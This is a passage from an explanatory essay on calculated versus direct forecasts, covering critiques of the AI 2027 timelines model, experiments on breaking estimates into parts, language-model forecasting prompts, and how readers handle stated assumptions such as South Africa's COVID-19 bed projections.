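Making the first AI system sixty billion times less capable by this measure delays the superhuman coder by thirteen years on the steady curve and by eight months on the other. A reader who made this change in the real model found that the most likely date stayed in mid-2026 but the median moved to 2035, presumably because many of the simulated futures used slower curves.

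The 10% was just as important. At 5%, the same calculation gives 51 months, and at 15% it gives 28. The original model varied most of its inputs at random but held this one fixed. METR's 11 data points were also too few to show which curve was right. Titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the two fit almost equally well. By 2030, however, one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

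The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. Correcting everything that titotal and another critic had found, along with a few problems the forecasters had noticed themselves, moved one forecaster's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered his probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters agreed that one can draw many curves through the data. But they defended the faster curve and said they should have given it more weight, because an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and steady doubling never reaches infinity.

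That is a fair argument for expecting the curve to steepen at some point. It doesn't show that the steepening had already begun in 2025, or that each doubling takes 10% less time rather than 5%, and the date depends on both. They defended the exercise much as Alexander had in 2013, replying that a flawed model combined with intuition ("vibes") is better than intuition alone.

The forecasters have since rebuilt the model and changed their dates several times. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the first model had. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that disagreement over the shape of the time-horizon curve could lead to "vastly different predictions". They added two ways to estimate how capable an AI would have to be to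 automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Daniel Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is some evidence for that date, but less than three independent forecasts would provide, because he guessed the inputs for all three methods and all three feed into the same model of AI progress.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) last revised their forecasts on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They all now expect an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give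 a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

The forecasters are back near their original date, with better evidence for it than they had in 2025. That evidence doesn't show that the original curve was right, because it is an estimate of how fast research is moving, not a measurement of how time horizons grow. It also doesn't test another structural assumption. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the model treats the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability in everything else as one more research milestone. Some people expect that step to be slow, for instance because data from other fields is hard to collect, and METR's estimate doesn't show whether they are right.

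### What varying the inputs finds and misses

*Sensitivity analysis* is the usual way to look for such weaknesses. In its simplest form, the analyst varies one input across its plausible range while keeping the others fixed, records how much the result changes, and repeats this for each input. This shows which guesses affect the result enough to be worth improving. It can also give a break-even value, such as the 2% chance of cancelling at which Karnofsky's travel insurance becomes worth buying.

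Sandberg and colleagues applied a version of this to the Drake equation. They fixed every factor except the origin of life at the most optimistic published value and still found a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Uncertainty about that one factor is therefore enough to produce their result, and a better estimate of how long civilisations last would not remove it.

Changing one input at a time can miss a danger that appears only when two inputs are wrong together. Suppose a hospital loses power only if the mains and the backup generator both fail, and each fails independently with a probability of 1%. The chance of losing power is then 0.01%. Raising either probability to 10% gives 0.1%, which the hospital might accept, but raising both gives 1%, which it might not. A Monte Carlo simulation would include that combination, but it would also need an estimate of how often the two errors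 occur together.

A sensitivity analysis also depends on the range of values tested. A more complicated version of the AI 2027 model came with an estimate of when AI systems would score 1.5 on a set of research tasks. The forecasters had to guess the highest score that any system could reach. They chose 2.0, tried values from 1.75 to 2.25, and reported that this made little difference. As titotal noted, every value they tried was above 1.5. A ceiling of 1.4 would have implied that AI systems would never score 1.5.

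A small effect also does not always mean that the result is robust. Varying the starting time horizon on the faster curve would have barely changed the result, because the curve was going to reach infinity anyway.

Errors in structure are the hardest to find by varying the probabilities. If Silver had moved all six of his probabilities together from 40% to 60%, his answer would have ranged only from 0.4% to 4.7%. A model that allows for the possibility that Trump is a strong candidate gives 18%, although it also starts every stage at 50%. In the hospital example, a flood that disables both the mains and the generator once in 200 cases would put the risk at 0.5% or more, however small the two separate probabilities were. An analyst can test a different structure by building a second model and comparing the answers, but only if she has thought of what the first model leaves out.

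The AI 2027 forecasters knew that their August 2026 model probably contained mistakes nobody had thought of. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead moved their personal forecasts later for that reason. Three months later they found that METR's estimate implied faster progress than they had expected, and that even the most aggressive version of the model had given progress that fast less than a 4% chance. They considered wrong inputs and wrong structure as explanations but could not settle on one. The unknown mistake had made their dates too late, so moving the dates later had made the forecasts worse. Widening the range in both directions would have been safer, because they could not tell whether an unknown mistake would make the dates too early or too late.

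## Whether calculated estimates are more accurate than direct ones

Errors in several guesses can compound and make a calculation less accurate than a direct estimate, but whether they do depends on how inaccurate the direct estimate would have been. Researchers have tested this by asking some people to estimate a quantity directly and others to estimate the numbers needed to calculate it, then comparing both results with the true value. Most of these experiments use quantities with a known value, such as the amount of tobacco a country grows. Probabilities of events are harder to test because comparing two methods requires many questions.

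### Film, tobacco and postcards

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton School. They asked about half of them directly for quantities such as the number of packs of Polaroid colour film that Americans used in 1970. The other students answered smaller questions. For the film, they estimated the population, the average family size, the percentage of families with a camera, the percentage of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each Polaroid owner used, and the percentage of the film that was colour. The people who wrote these smaller questions did not know the true answers.

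The students took the test in three groups, with different instructions and, in one group, cash prizes for accuracy. The table gives the median error ratio for direct estimates, then for calculated estimates.

| Quantity | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | not asked | 1.3, 1.3 | 1.4, 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts | 5.3, 2.2 | 5.4, 2.3 | 5.9, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid film | 21, 2.1 | 10, 7.0 | 5.1, 2.7 |
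| Pounds of tobacco grown | 103, 2.1 | 18, 7.4 | 9.0, 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | not asked | 831, 148 | 351, 185 |

Calculated estimates were significantly more accurate than direct ones in nine of the 13 comparisons and less accurate in only one, by a trivial amount. Calculation helped most with the quantities that students knew least about. For tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the calculated ones.

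Half of the students who calculated the number of postcards were still wrong by a factor of about 150 or more. The researchers had also chosen the parts of the calculation for the students, whereas a person working alone would have to choose them. In a small follow-up, 11 students who broke two problems down themselves did worse than 11 who used a ready-made breakdown, although the groups were too small to rule out chance.

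### When the parts are harder than the whole

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected in *Judgmental Decomposition* that calculation helps mainly when the answer is a very large number that people don't know. They first reexamined a 1988 study by MacGregor and two colleagues. For six problems with very large, unfamiliar answers, calculation had reduced the error ratio of the group's average answer from 99 to 3. For five problems with smaller answers, on which people largely agreed, it had increased the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

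They then ran a new experiment in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates.

| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
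| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Calculated estimates were more accurate than direct ones for five of the six very large quantities and less accurate for three of the four others. Only five of the ten differences were statistically significant. Calculation was more accurate in four of those (the coin, the area of the US, car accidents and wheat) and less accurate in the fifth (Argentine immigrants).

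MacGregor and Armstrong had named three conditions for calculation to work, and wheat met all of them: the answer is hard to estimate directly, people can estimate the parts more accurately than the whole, and the errors in the parts are not strongly correlated.

In the question about Argentine immigrants, the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, a factor of ten. The guesses for each part varied just as much, so multiplying them gave answers whose middle half ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. One part was the population of the United States, which MacGregor and Armstrong had expected people to know, but the median guess was wrong by a factor of two.

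Car accidents are the opposite case. The middle half of the direct guesses lay between about 100,000 and 1.5 million, far below the true 24.1 million. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that people who have no feel for very large numbers choose a smaller one that seems more reasonable. One of their own examples is a misprint in the 1975 article, which gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the figure, and no one questioned it. A calculation can avoid this problem by letting people work with smaller or more familiar numbers.

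That advantage may not carry over to most probabilities. People who estimate the chance that a bill will pass don't have to think in tens of millions, and a direct answer of 40% when the truth is 60% is wrong by a factor of 1.5, not 93. The advantage might hold for very small probabilities, such as the chance that an American will die of botulism next year. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that example and put the chance at 1 in 100 million, but they did not test any such case.

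People can be nearly as overconfident in calculated estimates as in direct ones, even when the calculated estimates are more accurate. In the 1994 experiment, people who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. Those who calculated expected 33%, and 9% were. Their gap was smaller only because they expected fewer of their answers to be that close.

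*Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* found the same problem with work times. Advanced programming students estimated how long they would need for whole projects and for the separate tasks within them, giving both a best guess and a range of possible times. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails of those ranges, and breaking the projects into tasks didn't help. A procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits did reduce their overconfidence.

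### Multiplying the chances of steps

Forecasters often estimate the probability of an event by listing the steps it requires and multiplying their probabilities, as Nate Silver did with Trump's six stages. The blogger niplav reviewed the evidence for this method in *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* (2023). A 2006 review of forecasting research by Michael Lawrence and colleagues had found few studies that compared forecasters who used decomposition with a control group.

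In one of those few, people extended a series of figures more accurately when they estimated the trend, seasonal pattern and random part separately. In another, several special events had disturbed a series at once, and people did better when they estimated each event's effect separately. As niplav points out, these tasks are very different from multiplying the probabilities of steps toward a yes-or-no outcome. The review also warned that decomposition can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if making many judgements tires people.

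One reader replied that sports forecasting supports the method, since the only sensible way to estimate a team's chance of winning the World Cup is from its chances in each match. This is plausible for sports, where a forecaster can base those chances on thousands of earlier matches and the tournament's rules set the steps. Someone who invents the steps toward a political or technological event has no such record or rules to rely on.

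Another reader saw a problem for any experiment on this question, because asking people to break a forecast down makes them think about it for longer, and that alone might improve their forecasts. In the original post, niplav had suggested an experiment that would partly avoid this problem. Four forecasters would make 70 forecasts between them, break down a randomly chosen subset, and spend 20 minutes on each forecast whether or not they broke it down.

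Later research on skilled forecasters provides only indirect evidence. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found that training in probability and working in teams each improved accuracy. But they did not isolate which parts of the training helped, so the result doesn't test whether multiplying the probabilities of separate steps makes estimates more accurate.

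The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) studied a related technique, in which experts on AI built simple networks of questions whose answers would change the probability of some final event. The study tested whether this technique produces informative questions, not whether a probability calculated from the network is more accurate than a direct one. The final question would also be a poor test of accuracy, because it asks whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100 (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024).

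### Forecasts by language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make such experiments easier to run because researchers can put the same question to a model under many different instructions. niplav (2024) gave GPT-4 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all of which were settled after the model's training ended. In one condition, niplav asked for only a probability. In the other, niplav asked the model to list the factors that were necessary and sufficient for a "yes", estimate the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiply the probabilities.

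The comparison scored each method by the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so a perfect score is 0. Direct forecasts scored −0.439 and multiplied ones −0.206. This surprised niplav, who had put a 75% chance on the direct forecasts winning. But only the model that multiplied could write out any reasoning, which is the problem with effort that the reader had described. In niplav's view, multiplying pushes probabilities too close to zero, but the extra thinking more than makes up for it. Simply telling the model to think step by step might do even better, and niplav gave that a 55% chance.

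In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 instructions on four models from 2024, using 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. A control instruction asked for a probability but left the model free to explain itself. The table shows how some of the other instructions changed the Brier score. A positive number means the forecasts became less accurate.

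| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from guessed parts) | +0.008 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Of these five, only Bayesian reasoning had a statistically significant effect, though a simpler analysis also found a significant benefit from starting with past frequencies. Forecasts made with Bayesian reasoning were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control. The models could not look anything up, so they had to supply the numbers for calculations from memory. Updating on several such numbers seems to have made their forecasts more extreme without making them better informed.

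A second experiment included an instruction, written by expert human forecasters, to estimate the odds of the event, then estimate them again supposing each of two or three related statements was true, and finally give overall odds. This instruction worsened the Brier score by 0.023. Schoenegger and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a method, not of carrying it out correctly, so the tests do not show that calculation always harms a model's forecasts. The models are also old now, and newer ones reason much more before answering.

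In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used newer models that could search the web. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and answered them. Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast using the original research and the subquestions and answers. Its Brier score was 0.132, compared with 0.141 without the subquestions.

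The 95% confidence intervals for the two scores, 0.115–0.149 and 0.122–0.161, overlap. This doesn't rule out a real difference, because both sets of forecasts are for the same questions and a hard question raises both scores. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times, the forecasts with subquestions did better in 94.4% of the samples, which is suggestive but not conclusive evidence that subquestions improve accuracy.

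The cause of the improvement is also unclear, because forecasts with subquestions drew on more research, some of it two days newer. The answers to the subquestions improved Gemini's calibration but made it slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Gemini read these answers before giving its own probability, and nobody combined them by arithmetic, so the experiment is better evidence for researching the parts of a question than for calculating with them.

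Bosse and colleagues also report that only about 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes". This suggests another explanation for niplav's result with GPT-4. If 30% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, and one who always says 30% has a score of 0.21. A method that lowers every probability can therefore improve the score even if the step probabilities it multiplies contain no information.

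Small gains like these take many questions to confirm. In Schoenegger and colleagues' test, the effect of breaking an event into parts had a standard deviation of about 0.13 across forecasts. With that much variation, a test of 70 questions would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.03 or more, even if forecasters answered every question both with and without breaking it into parts. Confirming a gain of 0.009 would take about 800 questions.

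### The same evidence with and without a formula

A fairer test gives both methods the same evidence. In *LEAP*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model collect evidence on each question and then make two forecasts from it. For the direct forecast, the model read all the evidence together and gave its answer. For the calculated forecast, it read each item separately and labeled how strongly that item supported each possible answer. A fixed rule turned the labels into numbers, and Bayes' theorem combined them with a prior probability.

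The calculation improved the Brier score for three of the five models tested, in one case from 0.297 to 0.192, and worsened it by less than 0.01 for the other two. Chen and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time on a smaller set of questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Direct forecast | 0.269 |
| Direct forecast, with the same prior supplied | 0.251 |
| Calculation without a prior | 0.281 |
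| Calculation that counts overlapping evidence as separate | 0.230 |
| Full calculation | 0.206 |

Without the prior, the calculation was less accurate than the direct forecast. The prior came from historical data where available, and otherwise from the model's background knowledge or an even split between the answers. The prior also improved the direct forecast, but the full calculation was still clearly more accurate, so the formula itself also helped.

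Halving the strength of all the evidence in the formula gave a score of 0.217, and doubling it gave 0.214, both much better than the direct forecast's score. The numbers attached to the labels therefore did not have to be exact, which supports Alexander's view that rough inputs can be good enough. However, these numbers described evidence the model had actually found. Some of the tasks also involved finding facts rather than predicting events, so the scores do not measure forecasting alone.

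Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, used measured data more directly. To forecast whether a share price will be above some level on a given day, for example, their system starts with a probability from a standard statistical model and data on how much the price moves. It then multiplies the odds by the language model's guess at the effect of other news. If the starting probability is 40% (odds of 2 to 3) and the guess for a ceasefire is 1.5, the odds become even and the forecast is 50%.

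On questions from two betting sites, this system had Brier scores of 0.123 and 0.087, compared with 0.134 and 0.103 when the same language model searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose. The two systems also searched for different things, so the formula can't explain the whole difference. Cao and colleagues tested the formula separately on 37 events. The model scored 0.076 with the formula and 0.082 when it combined the same kind of evidence in prose. A difference that small on 37 events could easily be luck.

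In their results, the guessed multipliers improved accuracy only slightly. On 369 questions about whether some value would cross a threshold, the starting probability alone scored 0.098, and adding the multipliers improved the score to 0.094. Another language model compared the multipliers for share prices with what had happened, and judged that 73% were in the right direction and that many more were too strong than too weak.

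Many small exaggerations can add up to near certainty. *CHAIN* (2026), which describes another forecasting system, gives an example in which 39 chains of causes combine to give a probability of 99.999%. Starting from even odds, 39 independent pieces of evidence would produce that figure if each multiplied the odds by only about 1.34. The language model's own estimate was 60%, and the system blended the two into a forecast of 84%. The event happened, so the calculation alone would have scored better this time. But a forecaster who says 99.999% should be wrong only once in 100,000 forecasts, and one success is no evidence of that. The blending is a form of the middle view, because the calculation adjusts the model's own estimate without replacing it.

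### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have compared judgement with calculation since the middle of the twentieth century, calling these *clinical and statistical prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert considers everything known about a case and gives an overall judgement, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the information. Paul Meehl's 1954 book reviewed about twenty studies and found that the formulas almost always did at least as well as the experts. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were substantially better in only a small minority of the studies.

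One of these comparisons, by Hillel Einhorn in 1972, was nearly the only earlier evidence for decomposition that Armstrong and colleagues could find. Einhorn studied patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Doctors rated separate features of tissue samples and also judged the overall severity of the disease. A formula combining the separate ratings predicted patients' survival times better than the overall judgements did.

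The formulas don't need precise weights. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that adding up the relevant factors, with equal weight on each, often predicts better than an expert. Someone still has to choose the factors and know whether each one raises or lowers the estimate. Experts are often good at that, and at rating each factor. But they combine the ratings inconsistently and may judge the same case differently on another day, while a formula gives the same answer every time.

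This research supports one part of Alexander's argument, that people are bad at combining numbers in their heads, as the doctors were in the mammogram problem. It doesn't support his claim that guessed inputs will be good enough, because the inputs in these studies were test results, records or ratings of an actual case. Dawes made up only the weights. Chen and colleagues' method also uses a rough convention for the strength of each piece of evidence, but the evidence is real. In Ord's estimate for the collider, by contrast, nobody had observed anything from which to work out the chance of disaster if the safety argument was flawed.

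A formula can also rank cases well without giving correct probabilities. Suppose a hospital gives each patient one point for each of three warning signs. The points may put the patients in roughly the right order of risk, which is enough to decide whom to treat first. But to say that a patient with two points has a 30% chance of dying, the hospital must know what share of earlier patients with two points died. Someone who invents the inputs for an event that has never happened has no such data, so the success of simple scoring rules is no reason to trust the percentage they calculate.

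### Where calculation has won

For quantities, calculating an estimate from its parts most clearly improved accuracy when direct answers were very poor and people knew more about the parts. The review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* recommends the method for highly uncertain estimates, especially those involving very large numbers or unfamiliar units. A number's size alone is an unreliable guide to when the method will help, because it depends on the unit. The distance from New York to San Francisco, for example, is a few thousand miles, or more than 150 million inches.

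MacGregor and Armstrong propose a check for important estimates that starts with asking about 20 people for a direct answer. They suggest considering calculation only if people are unsure of their answers and the highest quarter of those answers averages at least seven digits. The next step is to compare how much people's answers vary under each method, and to use the direct estimate if the direct answers vary less. This check would have led to the right choice for five of the six very large quantities in their own experiment, but not for car accidents, where calculation helped most. The direct guesses there varied less than the calculated ones because nearly everyone had guessed far too low. People may agree because they share the same mistake, so it also helps to ask whether they have any experience with numbers of that size.

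For probabilities of events, the best results came from calculations that started with a reasonable prior, used evidence that somebody had looked up, and did not count overlapping evidence twice. The formula then combined the prior and the evidence, which people and language models do badly on their own. When language models had to supply the inputs from memory, instructions to calculate did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. The exception is niplav's experiment, but there the model that multiplied was also the only one that could reason before answering.

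In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this a rule for the forecasting system they train. They tell it to calculate only with numbers it has found in its research and to skip the calculation if it would have to invent them, because "a guess passed through a simulation remains a guess". They did not compare forecasts made with and without the rule. The restriction is a sensible precaution when estimating the probability of an event, but it is too strict as a general rule. The people who calculated the number of car accidents were also guessing, but their typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 2 because they guessed the parts much more accurately than the whole.

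## Whether readers keep the assumptions in mind

A conditional estimate informs readers only as long as they remember the condition. Some forget it, as the headline about Ord's collider talk and the misread pandemic scenarios showed. We can't tell from these cases how common the mistake is, or why someone would ignore an "if" they had just read.

### Two newspapers and a bill

People can't think through every way the evidence might bear on a question. *Real and Assumed Information* (Augenblick, Backus and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people choose one way, called a model, and then reason correctly as if they had observed that it was true. They give the model, or "assumed information", the same weight as real information.

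Suppose two newspapers report on whether a bill will pass, and without their reports the chance is 50%. One paper has a good source and is right 90% of the time, while the other is right only 50% of the time. Nobody can tell which is which. You have read only one of them, and it says the bill will pass.

You will put the chance at 90% if you assume the first paper is the good one, and at 50% if you assume it is the bad one, since you have then learned nothing. The two assumptions are equally likely to be true, so the right answer is 70%, the average of the two estimates. If you give a yes-or-no event a probability of p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is also the Brier score you should expect if p is right.

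| What the reader assumes | Stated chance | Variance, or expected Brier score | Actual average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first paper is good | 90% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| The second paper is good | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *Average of these two readers* | | *0.17* | *0.25* |
| Either paper may be good | 70% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Readers who assume one model are overconfident on average, with a mean variance of 0.17 compared with 0.21 for a reader who considers both. They also score worse than they expect, because the bill passes 70% of the time after such a report.

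The difference of 0.04 between 0.21 and 0.17 is also the variance of the two readers' answers, 90% and 50%. In this theory, disagreement among people with the same evidence measures the uncertainty their assumptions leave out. But that holds only if people choose their assumptions independently and choose the more likely ones more often. If they all take the same assumption from one well-known report, they will agree and still be too confident.

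Thinking harder about the same evidence can make people less confident, even though more evidence usually makes them more confident. For example, a reader who is 90% confident drops to 70% after realising that the second paper may be the good one, despite learning nothing new about the bill.

The theory also suggests why some arguments don't change anyone's mind. Suppose Ann trusts the first paper, which reports that the bill will pass, and Ben trusts the second, which reports that it will fail. Ann puts the chance of passage at 90% and Ben puts it at 10%. Showing Ben the first paper won't change his estimate, because he thinks it is worthless. If each admits only that either paper may be the reliable one, Ann moves to 70% and Ben to 30%. Once they have shared both their reports and their doubts, they agree on 50%. Something similar may explain why so few people changed their minds in the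 2022 tournament on extinction.

### A line through the dots

The same four researchers tested the theory with scatterplots. Their plan, *Preregistration for TAO-RRT Project* (2024), was to recruit 600 people online and show each 15 plots of sales over time. For each plot, people moved one slider to predict sales on a later date and another to say how uncertain they were.

A sales prediction from a trend line is uncertain partly because sales scatter around the trend and partly because nobody knows exactly how steep the trend is. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 10, so its variance is 100, and doubt about the slope adds another 100 at some date. The correct standard deviation is then about 14. At a date twice as far from the start of the trend line, doubt about the slope adds 400, and the correct standard deviation is about 22. Someone who treats their own line as the true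 one will give 10 for both dates.

On some plots the researchers drew the true trend line, which removed all doubt about the slope. On some of these they also increased the scatter until the prediction was just as uncertain as it was without the line. People who allow for uncertainty from both the slope and the scatter should set the second slider to the same place on these plots as on the plots without the line.

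Little, Moore and colleagues (2025) found in *Assumptions, Disagreement, and Overprecision* that people's stated uncertainty responded more to scatter than to doubt about the trend. Where the trend was more doubtful, people were more overconfident and disagreed more with each other. Professional economic forecasters were also overconfident, and more so on the questions where they disagreed more. In an earlier pilot, the difference between the responses to scatter and to doubt about the trend was 16 times its standard error, according to Augenblick's registration of the trial, *Model uncertainty and overprecision (TAO-RRT)* (2024). Chance can hardly explain this difference, although the ratio doesn't show how large it was.

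Like someone doing a calculation, the people in this experiment chose their own trend lines, perhaps without noticing that they had assumed anything. The reader of a conditional estimate can see the assumption in print, which may make it easier to question. But Augenblick and colleagues suggest that accepting an assumption may make it hard to go back and consider others. They compare this to the drawing that can be seen as a vase or as two faces, but not as both at once.

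### Numbers that everyone knows are arbitrary

Hanson's worry about anchoring also applies to readers. Their own estimates may stay close to an author's number even after the author has said that it means nothing.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known demonstration that an irrelevant number can shift people's estimates. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was higher or lower than that percentage, and then estimated the share. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

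Arbitrary numbers don't always have such a strong influence. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis re-examined a famous result in which arbitrary numbers had changed how much people would pay for ordinary goods, and found only very weak effects. Tversky and Kahneman also made people compare their answer with the wheel's number before giving it. Someone who reads "suppose the computer has a 5% chance of breaking each month" doesn't have to make that comparison. Staying close to the 5% isn't a mistake if the writer chose it because it seemed about right, and is clearly a mistake only if the number is purely for illustration.

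Merely thinking about an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then thought the victory they had imagined more likely (*The effect of imagining an event on expectations for the event*, 1978). Ross, Lepper and colleagues tested something closer to a stated assumption in *Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (1977). They gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain some later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide. In one experiment, explaining the event made it seem more likely even though people knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

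Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Those who read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it. Those who had to imagine vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. A student who pictures her screen going dark the night before an essay is due might raise her estimate of a breakdown, while one who struggles with twelve multiplications might not. These experiments are decades old, and they measured what people thought straight afterwards, not how long the effect lasts.

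A calculated number can also mislead by being precise. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer found in *Show Me the Numbers* (2014) that people take a precise estimate as a sign that its author is confident. That is reasonable with the best forecasters, since rounding makes their forecasts less accurate. But a formula produces digits whether or not anyone is confident. A monthly chance of 5% gives a yearly chance of 45.96%, and someone who only meant to say "about half, if I'm right about the 5%" may report 46%. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's complaint about false authority, which applies even when the author has explicitly called the input a guess.

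### Experts who disagree

Readers might notice an assumption more easily if they see somebody else's estimate based on a different one. In one experiment, 130 students in New York read two experts' forecasts of how far the sea would rise at ports in southern California over fifty years. In one version, one expert said 10 inches and the other 40. In another, both said 10 to 40 inches. In a third, one said 10 to 25 inches and the other 25 to 40. Some students read that both experts had used the same climate model, and others read that they had used different models.

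How the experts disagreed clearly affected the students' confidence in their own estimates, which averaged 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the experts said 10 and 40, and 4.3 when both gave the full range. Whether the experts had used one model or two had no detectable effect on any measure. That fits the theory of assumed information, but the test was weak. Every student saw all three patterns of disagreement, but only about 32 read each description of the models, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the number of models.

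The students also understated the uncertainty in the forecasts. The forecasts always spanned 30 inches, but the students' own ranges averaged 20 to 23 inches. In a follow-up with 937 adults, the averages were 16 to 18 inches, and the ranges were about as narrow when people were asked for one with a 90% chance of containing the answer. People narrowed the range most when the experts gave two separate ranges, perhaps because the point where the two met looked like an agreed answer.

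An author who shows two conflicting answers may keep the uncertainty visible but lose credibility. In an experiment in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, people who read about the effectiveness of a medicine rated sources who contradicted each other about half a standard deviation less credible than sources who were ambiguous. The difference was about the same when the sources were doctors. This gives authors a reason to merge conflicting results into one range or number. Yet two of the three climate-forecasting specialists interviewed for *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) thought that misunderstandings were especially likely when somebody combines several forecasts into a single summary. Three interviews are little evidence, but South Africa's experience with COVID-19 suggests what can happen to such a summary.

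### Ordering hospital beds

In March 2020 the South African health department asked researchers to project the epidemic so it could plan beds, staff, drugs and money. The researchers gave their results as scenarios and ranges, with sensitivity analyses. In *The role of modelling and analytics in South African COVID-19 planning*, Meyer-Rath, Hounsell and colleagues (2023) report that health planners did not always find the uncertainty useful. Especially when they had to find extra resources, planners "reverted to simply using our median estimates" to set budgets and order exact quantities.

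This is the modellers' own observation, and it doesn't prove that the planners had forgotten the ranges. A purchase order needs one number, but the best number depends on the range. If a missing ventilator does nine times as much harm as an unused one, a planner should order enough to have a 90% chance of meeting the need. The median is the right choice only if a missing ventilator and an unused one are equally bad, and a planner who keeps only the median can't adjust it when they aren't.

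But using the whole range would not have helped much in this case. The table compares the group's first projections, for an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario, with the estimates from its updated model four months later.

| | Projected in May 2020 | Estimated in September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 48.7–51.7 million by October | 15.2 million by September |
| General hospital beds needed at the peak | 72,281–77,899 | about 12,500 |
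| Intensive care beds needed at the peak | 24,150–31,656 | more than 2,000 |
| Deaths | 40,223–43,759 by October | 37,000 by November |

The two scenarios' infection totals differed by only about 6%, but both were more than three times too high. Both assumed that everyone who was going to be exposed would be exposed in a single wave, and both underestimated how much government restrictions and people's own caution would slow the virus. The projected number of deaths was close because another error offset this one. The first model used death rates that the group had misread from international data.

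So the gap between the scenarios reflected uncertainty within a set of assumptions, but not the chance that the assumptions were wrong. A planner who ordered beds for the optimistic scenario would still have ordered almost six times too many. To do better, she would have had to remember the assumption of a single wave and ask what would happen without it.

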